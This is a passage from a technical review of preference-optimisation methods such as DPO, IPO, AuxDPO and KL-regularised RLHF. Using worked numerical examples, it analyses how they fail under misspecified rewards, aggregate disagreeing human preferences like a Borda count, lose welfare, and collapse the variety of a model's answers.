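In one example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is added to the first response's score and subtracted from the second's. The third score is always 0. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0). No value of θ gives implied rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so DPO finds the closest fit, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears.

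Suppose the dataset compares the first response with the third 50 times and each other pair five times. DPO fits the most common pair by raising θ, which makes the best response the least likely of the three. More data in the same proportions would give the same result.

| Method and data | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
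| IPO, unequal counts | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| RLHF optimum | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 |

The reference covers all three responses equally well, so poor coverage is not the cause. Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model is accurate. It maximises penalised reward rather than fit to the comparisons, so its optimum can't have a lower average reward than the reference.

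The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each response an adjustable offset inside the DPO loss. It allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged if added to the rewards, to a close approximation when β is large. In the example, the first two responses must have equal offsets, and the third can have any offset. With θ = −0.5 at β = 1, the policy's implied rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives 1, 2 and 0, which is an exact fit regardless of the counts.

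AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but not far enough. The DPO and IPO figures in the table correspond to β = 1, where the exact RLHF optimum is at about θ = −1, twice as far from the reference as AuxDPO's solution. Gopalan and colleagues guarantee that AuxDPO comes close to the optimum only when β is large.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO, a smaller gap than with UltraFeedback.

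It is unclear whether the theory explains these gains. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero meet the restriction exactly. Gopalan and colleagues enforce it loosely, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets might help in some other way, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

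### One regulariser for good and bad prompts

All of a model's prompts also share one β. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this is a problem even when the policy can represent any distribution. Their ideal policy produces responses in the same proportions as people choose them. They prove that if a loss of the same general type as DPO or IPO moves the policy closer to this ideal on prompts where the reference is poor, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference already matched it.

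Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time on each of two prompts. The reference model produces A 50% of the time on the first and 73% on the second. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of A by e on both prompts. This raises A to 73% on the first, matching people's preference, but to 88% on the second. At β = 10, A stays close to 73% on the second prompt, at 75%, but reaches only 52% on the first.

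Whether this counts as damage depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants the highest average reward would welcome the rise to 88%. The theorem is a stronger objection for one who wants the model's answers to reflect how people's preferences are divided.

Hu and colleagues' second criterion is that the policy should move from the reference at large β to the ideal at small β. As β shrinks, DPO and IPO instead approach a policy that always gives the most popular response. In a test with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both methods did this at β = 0.00001.

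Their alternative, TYPO, adds two terms (they write λ for β):

log(1 + π(rejected)/π(preferred)) + β KL(πref ‖ π)

The first term in TYPO's loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference. The second is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so it averages over the reference's responses rather than the policy's. If the reference is already ideal, it minimises both terms, so TYPO preserves it. The second term becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference produces. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous label, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of (2 + β)/(2 + 2β), which is 95% at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

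Hu and colleagues' last criterion concerns limits on training, such as early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or the network's capacity. If such a limit rules out the optimum that DPO and RLHF share, each method instead favours the best remaining policy under its own objective, and these policies can differ. In a three-response test, the two methods' results matched without weight decay and diverged as it increased.

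Early stopping helps keep DPO near the reference policy on pairs with a single label, but it can also break the equivalence with RLHF that justified the loss. The derivation of that equivalence is therefore weak evidence for how DPO behaves in practice.

### What the remedies hold fixed

The most common remedy adds a supervised term, −log π(preferred), which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response itself, not just a larger lead over the rejected one. In the brevity example with a unanimous label, β = 1 and equal weight on the two terms, training stops at about θ = 1.3. A then has a probability of 0.71, compared with zero at the DPO optimum. But C still rises from 0.01 to 0.17, because the term doesn't limit the probability of any particular response outside the dataset. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates but raised them less than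 filtering did.

A supervised term doesn't fix misspecification or, as the previous section explained, poor coverage. In Gopalan and colleagues' unequal dataset, the first response wins about 38 of the 60 comparisons, so the term would mostly push the policy towards that response and away from the best one. Gopalan and colleagues also tested DPOP, a DPO variant with a term that supports preferred responses, and it too ranked the best response last.

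Filtering also has a drawback, since it discards most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them in a planned order. With LLaMA-3-8B and UltraFeedback, this approach did better than DPOP and than DPO with a supervised term.

Im and colleagues' remedy penalises changes in the pair's total probability, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the preferred one. In the brevity example, an exact version would hold C at 0.01, but only by preventing θ from moving. A language model has more ways to satisfy the penalty. The penalty uses average probabilities per token, because whole-response probabilities are tiny and depend heavily on length. If both averages start at 0.5 and the rejected one falls to 0.3, the preferred one has to rise to 0.7 to avoid a penalty. Im and colleagues report a relative gain of over 20% on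 AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their method also normalises the DPO loss by length, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

Token weights target what the two responses have in common. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain correct arithmetic, and DPO lowers the probability of every token in it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely. They take its inner product with the gradient for the paired preferred response and with the average gradient for all preferred responses. If s is the larger of the two, the token's weight is

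w = σ(−s / largest |s| in the response)

A token whose gradient aligns with those of the preferred responses gets a small weight, so training suppresses it less. Unlike filtering, this weighting keeps every pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred response's probability won't fall.

Across 11 benchmarks, the method's average score was 0.97 points above DPO's. But its formula only allows token weights between 0.27 and 0.73 and gives a neutral token 0.5, so it roughly halves the overall push against rejected responses. Some of the gain could come from this weaker push rather than from choosing the right tokens.

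Early stopping limits how far all the parameters move. It works well in the brevity example, where A is most likely at about θ = 1, and the brief rise in *ACPO* suggests that the same can happen in real training. But it doesn't help when a response becomes less likely from the first step, as A would in the brevity example with a uniform reference. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.63% of the preferred responses that had become less likely after one pass kept falling in each of the next three. Early stopping doesn't help with Gopalan and colleagues' unequal dataset either, because the average reward falls as soon as θ rises above zero, and every stopping point is worse than the reference.

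## Whose preferences does the solution follow when people disagree?

Even with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, a method has to combine many people's judgements into one policy. When no set of rewards fits those judgements, the loss determines how the conflict is resolved. DPO and IPO both rank responses by average win rate and differ only in how far apart they place them.

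### Why both methods follow the average win rate

As before, let w(y) be the average win rate of response y against responses from the comparison distribution μ, and let s(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)) be its gain over the reference. IPO's solution is s(y) = w(y)/β plus a constant, so ordering responses by gain is the same as ordering them by average win rate.

DPO has no such formula, but at a finite minimum the derivative of its loss with respect to every score is zero. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out this condition. For each response y that μ can produce, it amounts to

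E[σ(β(s(y) − s(y′)))] = w(y), with y′ drawn from μ

The left side is the average win rate that the trained policy predicts for y. DPO therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, even when it cannot reproduce the individual percentages. The left side equals F(s(y)), where F(x) is the average of σ(β(x − s(y′))). F is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate also has a higher gain. With a uniform reference, the most likely response is therefore the one with the highest average win rate.

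This is the Borda count, a very old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Up to scale, a candidate's total is its average win rate when all rivals count equally. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, seem to have been the first to prove that reward learning from people who disagree matches this rule. They assume uniformly drawn pairs and credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results on ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and to other comparison distributions.

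The argument works for a loss f if f′(z) + f′(−z) is the same at every z, because the condition then depends on the percentages only through their average. The logistic and squared losses have this property, and label smoothing preserves it. The exponential and hinge losses lack it, so they can order responses differently. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses whose optima match other voting rules.

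### A response that beats every other can come second

Suppose people choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. A beats both B and C, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. But under uniform comparisons B has the highest average win rate, at 0.63, compared with 0.53 for A and 0.33 for C. The table gives the exact optima for a uniform reference.

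| Comparisons drawn from A, B, C | Method | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | IPO | 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | IPO | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | DPO | 1 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | DPO | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | IPO | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | DPO | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

People's preferences do not change in the last two rows. Most opponents are now copies of A, so B's big win over C counts for less, and A leads by 0.510 to 0.505. If B and C split the rest equally, A comes first only when it makes up more than 78% of the responses compared.

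β cannot make this correction. It multiplies or divides all the gaps together, so with a uniform reference B stays ahead of A at every β. Under either method, no β gives A more than about 35%. A large β combined with a reference that already favours A would keep A in front, but then the reference has made the choice and the preference data have slightly opposed it.

One argument for ranking B first is that a 95% win may reflect a strong preference, which a rule that counts only majorities ignores. But the evidence for B over A comes entirely from comparisons with C. Without C, A ranks first. With C included, DPO's implied rewards predict that people choose B over A 61% of the time, whereas they actually choose A 55% of the time.

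Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another known weakness of Borda counts, that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, A would come first under uniform comparisons if enough of its supporters falsely chose C over B to cut B's share of that comparison from 95% to 60%.

### A published example that doesn't fit

Azar and colleagues' last experiment uses four responses with the following preferences. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's, and the last column is the average win rate under uniform comparisons.

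| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

They report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks response 4 but DPO picks response 1, because response 1's 99% win rate over response 2 skews the result. Under uniform comparisons, response 1 can't be DPO's optimum. Response 4 has the highest average win rate by a wide margin, so both methods should favour it. Solving the conditions above at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference gives response 4 a probability of 0.78 under IPO and 0.9998 under DPO.

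Unequal sampling could produce the reported result, but response 1 has a higher average win rate than response 4 only if response 2 makes up at least 51% of the comparison distribution. Azar and colleagues describe the reference as uniform and don't mention a skewed comparison distribution.

Their explanation better fits the log-odds version of their general objective, which is guaranteed to match DPO only under the Bradley-Terry model. That version ranks responses by average log-odds, and a single near-certain win can dominate the average. It still favours response 4 on this matrix, by 0.82 to 0.60. Response 1 would overtake response 4 only if it beat response 2 more than 99.6% of the time, and DPO would still choose response 4 in that case.

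This doesn't change the argument that the reference policy has no effect on DPO's solution when one response always wins. But the example shouldn't count as evidence that DPO and IPO rank different responses first.

### What the choice of comparisons can fix

Chen and colleagues ask which sensible ranking properties IPO satisfies, and how the answer depends on μ. Their results on ranking carry over to DPO whenever it has a finite minimum, because both methods rank by the same quantity. They consider three properties:

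- A Condorcet winner should have the highest probability.
- Every member of the Smith set should be more likely than every response outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside the group.
- If the majority preferences form a consistent order, the policy should preserve that order.

For any comparison distribution μ fixed in advance, some set of preferences violates all three. The proof constructs these preferences based on μ. For example, the distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) put A first above, but B comes first again if A beats each rival 52.5% of the time instead of 55% and B beats C 97.5% of the time.

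If μ can depend on the preferences, it can restore the first two properties. For a Condorcet winner, it is enough for μ to pick the winner itself as almost every opponent. The winner then scores one half against its own copies, and everything else scores less. A similar argument from game theory covers the Smith set. But the developer has to know roughly which response should win before collecting the comparisons. Chen and colleagues reply that people and well-trained models already produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would. That helps, but in the A, B, C example the sampler would have to produce A at least 78% of the time, and a model that already does so hardly needs the training.

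The third property can be beyond repair. Suppose four responses have a consistent majority order, 1, 2, 3, 4, with these percentages:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2, and 3 over 4 | 55% |
| 1 over 3, and 2 over 4 | 75% |
| 1 over 4 | 65% |
| 2 over 3 | 85% |

Response 1 ranks above response 2 only if responses 1 and 2 together appear more than twice as often as 3 and 4. Response 3 ranks above response 4 only if responses 3 and 4 together appear more than twice as often as 1 and 2, so no distribution can produce both rankings.

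These problems disappear if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when i ranks above j and j above k, people choose i over k at least as often as they choose i over j or j over k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every response, so any μ preserves the order. All Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition, but the A, B, C example breaks it because A beats C less often than B does.

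### When sampling changes the spacing

Bradley-Terry preferences also make DPO's optimum independent of μ. If rewards r(y) fit the preferences, setting β × s(y) equal to r(y) reproduces every percentage exactly, so the predicted and actual average win rates agree whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse. When nearly all comparisons involve one pair, DPO's optimum has to match that pair's percentage. If the optimum is the same for every μ, it must therefore match every pair's percentage, which means a single set of rewards fits them all.

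Under Bradley-Terry preferences, IPO preserves the order of the rewards but not their relative spacing, because its margins depend on each response's average win rate, which changes with the opponents. Take rewards of 1, 0 and −5 for responses *a*, *b* and *c*. Both *a* and *b* beat *c* more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with *c* hardly distinguish them. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and opponents drawn uniformly, IPO's optimum makes *a* 4.7 times as likely as *b*. If *a* and *b* are each drawn 45% of the time, the ratio rises to 8.0. DPO's optimum makes *a* about 22,000 times as likely as *b* in both cases.

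Chen and colleagues turn this into a general theorem for IPO with strongly transitive preferences. Moving μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if strong opponents separate them better than weak ones do. The precise condition concerns how much more often the better response beats each opponent than the worse one does. When these differences are listed from the strongest opponent to the weakest, the average of the first m must be at least the overall average, for every m. Chen and colleagues show that this condition holds among the good responses when a few reasonably distinct ones compete against a long tail of bad ones, which seems a fair description of what a language model can write.

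For DPO, the paper states a weaker result, that a small move towards uniform sampling always shrinks a weighted average of the gaps. As stated, this can't be right for all preferences, because by the paper's own theorem the gaps don't move under Bradley-Terry preferences.

The comparison distribution therefore acts a little like a regulariser. With IPO, a developer can sharpen or flatten the policy by changing the source of the compared responses, even if β stays the same.

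### Mixed populations

So far this report has taken the percentages as given. Shirali and colleagues derive them from a population with several types of users, where each type has its own rewards and chooses according to its own Bradley-Terry model. A mixture of such models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across users as the goal.

In one of their examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type gives rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to short, medium and long summaries, the second gives 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium summaries have an average of 1. But the first and third types slightly prefer medium to short, and the second type's strong preference for short counts for at most one vote per comparison. Medium beats short 50.3% of the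 time, and beats long by the same amount, so DPO ranks medium first.

At β = 1 this does little harm, because DPO stays almost uniform and produces medium 34% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained on the true average reward. At β = 0.1 the figures are 36% and 2%. Lowering β makes DPO produce medium slightly more often, although a policy trained on the true average reward would almost stop producing it. A developer who expects weaker regularisation to reveal what people want therefore gets a policy that favours the wrong answer more strongly.

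Their larger simulation has 40 prompts and 40 responses, numbered around a circle. One type wants the response with the same number as the prompt, and the other two want the responses ten places before and ten places after it. Each type's reward falls linearly with distance from its target. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy for the average reward favours the two outer positions, while DPO favours the middle one, largely as expected from the average win rates.

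Anonymous comparisons can't determine a population's average reward, however many there are, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same comparisons. Shirali and colleagues propose two corrections, both of which require some information about who labelled which comparisons.

The first method corrects the DPO loss for disagreement between users. DPO in effect assumes that the chance of choosing one response over another is σ(average reward gap). The correction adds a term from a Taylor expansion, ½ σ″(average gap) × (variance of the gap across users). Developers can estimate the variance if each person labels at least two pairs. In the summary example, the average gap alone predicts that the medium summary beats the short one 42% of the time. The extra term raises the prediction to 49%, much closer to the true 50.3% but not close enough to reverse the order when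 the policy is fitted. In the 40-response simulation, the corrected loss favoured the outer positions, and increasing the extra term beyond its theoretical value worked better still.

In the second correction, one user of each type labels every pair, and training uses only the pairs where all of them agree. When they agree, the log-odds are the sum of the users' reward gaps, so multiplying β by the number of types recovers the average reward exactly. In the summary example, all three types would agree on medium against short only about 9% of the time, and the method would discard the rest. Short would be favoured in 73% of the agreements. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding data but requires more models.

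They also tested the second correction on Llama-3-8B, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The correction raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs, and that of separate reward models from 89.6% to 93.9%. These gains are modest, and they overstate the correction's benefit because the experiment kept drawing labels for each pair until all three users agreed. Using a reward model instead of DPO made a much bigger difference than the correction did.

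Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the comparison distribution could change the ranking of the answers in 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer in 136. For half of the questions whose ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

Disagreement can also be between criteria rather than people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, on prompts designed to elicit harm. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. Their remedy was to predict a range of rewards for each response and score the response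 by the low end, which penalises responses on which the labels conflict. The best version cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The average reward is not a neutral goal either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large reward gap means only that a person chooses consistently, so averaging gives more weight to people who answer consistently, whether or not they have more at stake. Shirali and colleagues themselves call how to aggregate preferences a social and policy question.

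### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that every user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where k measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. (The paper writes β for k, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

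Some loss of average utility is unavoidable for a method that uses only one comparison per user. Let k = 4.6, so that a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from the others, while 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison is then almost exactly 50–50, so the method can't identify A, even though A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08.

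| Method | Limit on KL from the reference | Distortion | At k = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, one comparison per user | none | at least (k/2) × c | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | any | exactly (k/2) × c | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | none | at most ((k/2) × c)² | 5.50 |
| RLHF and DPO, uniform comparisons | none | at most k × c | 4.69 |
| RLHF and DPO | worst case | grows exponentially with k | |

Here c = (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), which is close to 1 unless k is small. The bound for uniform comparisons comes from Alipour and Goyal's (2026) study of Borda counts, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. This bound is nearly the best possible, since Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is at least about k when k is large. Without a KL limit, the policy picks the response with the highest average win rate, so IPO is in the same position as DPO.

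Only the exponential case involves regularisation. Suppose k is still 4.6, and 96% of users have utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1 for responses a, b and c, while the other 4% give b a utility of 1 and the others 0. Response c is clearly the best. People choose a over b 70% of the time, but b beats c 4.9% of the time, while a beats c 4.6% of the time. If c makes up 99% of the compared responses, b therefore has a higher average win rate than a. If the reference produces a and b about equally and c almost never, a policy that has to stay near it can effectively choose only between a and b, and it moves towards b. The average utility of a is 0.21, about five times b's 0.04. At k = 10, a similar population makes this ratio about 640.

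β does matter here, in an unusual direction. If the reference gives c a probability of one in a million, DPO's optimum makes c more likely than b once β falls below about 0.23. Weaker regularisation rescues the policy by letting it reach the response that the comparisons rate correctly. No β makes it prefer a to b. The example also needs a comparison distribution very different from the reference. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the reference itself supplies the compared responses, so the exponential bound says little about that common case. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, they show that the distortion can be unlimited.

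Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure by looking for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in a majority of comparisons. In the example it would favour a over b, because people do, and in the earlier A, B, C example with no penalty it would always produce A. The guarantee follows from this definition, because the policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the best average utility, and the curve of the logistic function then limits how far its average utility can fall below that policy's.

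That guarantee covers only the average over all users, so a group with unusual preferences can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether a policy could give many overlapping groups the same guarantee at once if it receives some context about the user and can vary its answers accordingly.

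## How does regularisation affect the variety of a model's answers?

A method can rank responses exactly as people do and still produce a policy that gives nearly everyone the same answer. Variety matters for creative writing, questions on which people reasonably disagree, and hard problems where a user can sample many attempts and keep one that works.

### When concentration is the correct solution

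The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/β). If the rewards are equal, this factor is 1, so the responses keep the reference model's odds at every β, and a small β does not make them more evenly likely. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, the factor at β = 0.01 is e^10, or about 22,000, so a small β can make the model almost certain to choose the response with the slightly higher reward.

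*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a policy can concentrate on a few answers because training worked. The reward, the reference policy, the type of penalty and β together determine a target distribution. If that target is concentrated, a better optimiser will only make the policy reach it more reliably.

Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and a bad one, C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for C.

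| β | A, B, C if B's reward is 1 | A, B, C if B's reward is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53, 0.04, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.04, 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.0001 | 0.85, 0.15, 0.0001 |
| 0.037 | 0.94, 0.06, about 0 | 0.50, 0.50, about 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.94, 0.06, about 0 | 0.0007, 0.9993, about 0 |

When B's reward is slightly higher but the reference model favours A, the two are equally likely only when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the reference odds. With a gap of 0.1 and odds of 15 to 1, that value is 0.1/log 15 = 0.037. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this formula in a simulation with two good regions. According to the formula, the favoured region should switch at β = 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. With many good answers, however, this value differs from pair to pair, so no single β makes them all equally likely.

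*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse (concentration on one or a few responses) because the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference does. The premise is true, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by more than 10^43.

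### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ πref), is the reverse KL, and KL(πref ‖ π) is the forward KL. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". If we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the curve being unable to fit both peaks. A flexible enough policy can match the target exactly, and then both divergences are zero. Switching to a forward penalty does change the target, though. The optimum becomes

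π(y) = β πref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards again keep the reference's odds. When B's reward is 1.1, the forward penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.65 and 0.06 at β = 0.1, and 0.03, 0.96 and 0.006 at β = 0.01. So the policy still concentrates as β shrinks, but A's share falls roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. The bad answer fades just as slowly, which is a real cost.

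Other researchers blame the reverse KL for reduced variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) links it to a common pattern in which training improves a model's first attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding within many attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse-KL training reinforces the first successful solution it finds, and proposes approximating the forward KL to a target built from a group of sampled responses. These arguments are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, which describes only the exact optimum. The direction of the divergence can still matter when a policy cannot match its target or training stops before it does.

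### Rescaling the rewards

If the target is the problem, one remedy is to choose a different target. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for good responses. It then picks an anchor z, the good response that is most likely under the reference, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β(log πref(z) − log πref(y))

The added term cancels differences in the reference's probabilities for good responses, so all of them become equally likely at the optimum. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 0.01, B's reward becomes 1.027 whether it was originally 1 or 1.1, and A and B each have probability 0.5 at the optimum.

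MARA therefore ignores differences in quality above the threshold. The reference also no longer keeps rare responses unlikely there, so if a reward model wrongly gives one a high score, the optimum makes that response as likely as the anchor. The risk is smaller in practice because the algorithm rescales rewards only for responses that the policy has sampled.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

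The ordinary runs collapsed further than the closed-form solution predicts. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds of producing 1 rather than 2, so it should still produce some 2s, and no run should settle on 2 alone. The training process must have caused part of the collapse.

The results on open-ended chat are weaker. On a reward model not used in training, MARA averaged 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the forward version scored clearly higher. A measure of variety in meaning fell after training under every method. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4–12% more distinct high-scoring molecules, but their structures were not clearly more varied.

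*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If training treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, so rewards of 1 and 1.1 lead to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52. With a KL penalty added, the policy settles between these proportions and the reference. Dividing by probability suits tasks whose rewards have a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack.

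### Right-or-wrong rewards and limited capacity

When a program can check answers, developers often use a reward of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. Without a penalty, every policy that produces only valid outputs is equally good, including one that always repeats the same output. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a KL penalty selects among these policies. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the base model with its invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

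The share of valid outputs at a given β depends on the base model. For 90% of outputs to be valid, β has to be 0.23 if 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, and 0.45 if half are.

Dymetman then studied a policy that cannot represent the filtered model. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. The nine valid ones start and end with the same token. The policy is a bigram model, which generates each token using only the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when generating the last.

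At β = 0.02, an average of 99.6% of the KL-penalised policy's outputs were valid across eight random base models. But 70% of its probability would have had to move to match the filtered model's distribution. For a bigram policy fitted to minimise this amount, the figure was 36%. A second bigram policy, fitted to minimise the forward KL divergence from the filtered model, had a divergence of 0.95, compared with 5.86 for the KL-penalised policy.

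However, only 43% of the forward-KL policy's outputs were valid. A developer who needs correct outputs might reasonably prefer the concentrated policy, even though it is further from the intended distribution.

Limited capacity explains only part of the concentration. A bigram policy chooses each token from the previous one alone, so a policy that is always valid can use each middle token with only one first token. It can therefore cover at most three of the nine valid sequences. In Dymetman's main example, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, but 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

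The fall from three sequences to one happened because gradient ascent failed to find a higher-scoring policy that produces all three, not because of limited capacity. Among policies whose output is always valid, the objective is highest for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Spreading probability over the three sequences in the base model's proportions gives a smaller divergence than always producing 000, so the three-sequence policy scores higher at every β.

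Dymetman reports a similar failure in a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the early gradient towards validity was so steep that the policy concentrated before it could spread out. Starting training from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests that developers should lower β in stages.

### Matching how people are divided

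The KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ πref) = H(π) + E[log πref(y)]

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y), and it is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The other part rewards responses that are likely under the reference. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own coefficient:

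maximise over π: E[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E[log πref(y)]

The optimum is proportional to πref(y)^(β/α) e^(r(y)/α), and setting α = β recovers the usual penalty. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model makes B ten times as likely as A.

| Objective | α | β | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99999 |
| Usual KL penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Separate coefficients | 1 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
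| Entropy only | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

A small β causes the loss of variety that Slocum and colleagues blame on the KL penalty. They note that at β = 0.1 the penalty turns an 80% majority into 99.9999% of the outputs. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the same penalty matches people's choices. Separate coefficients allow α to stay near 1 without giving full weight to a reference that favours some answers.

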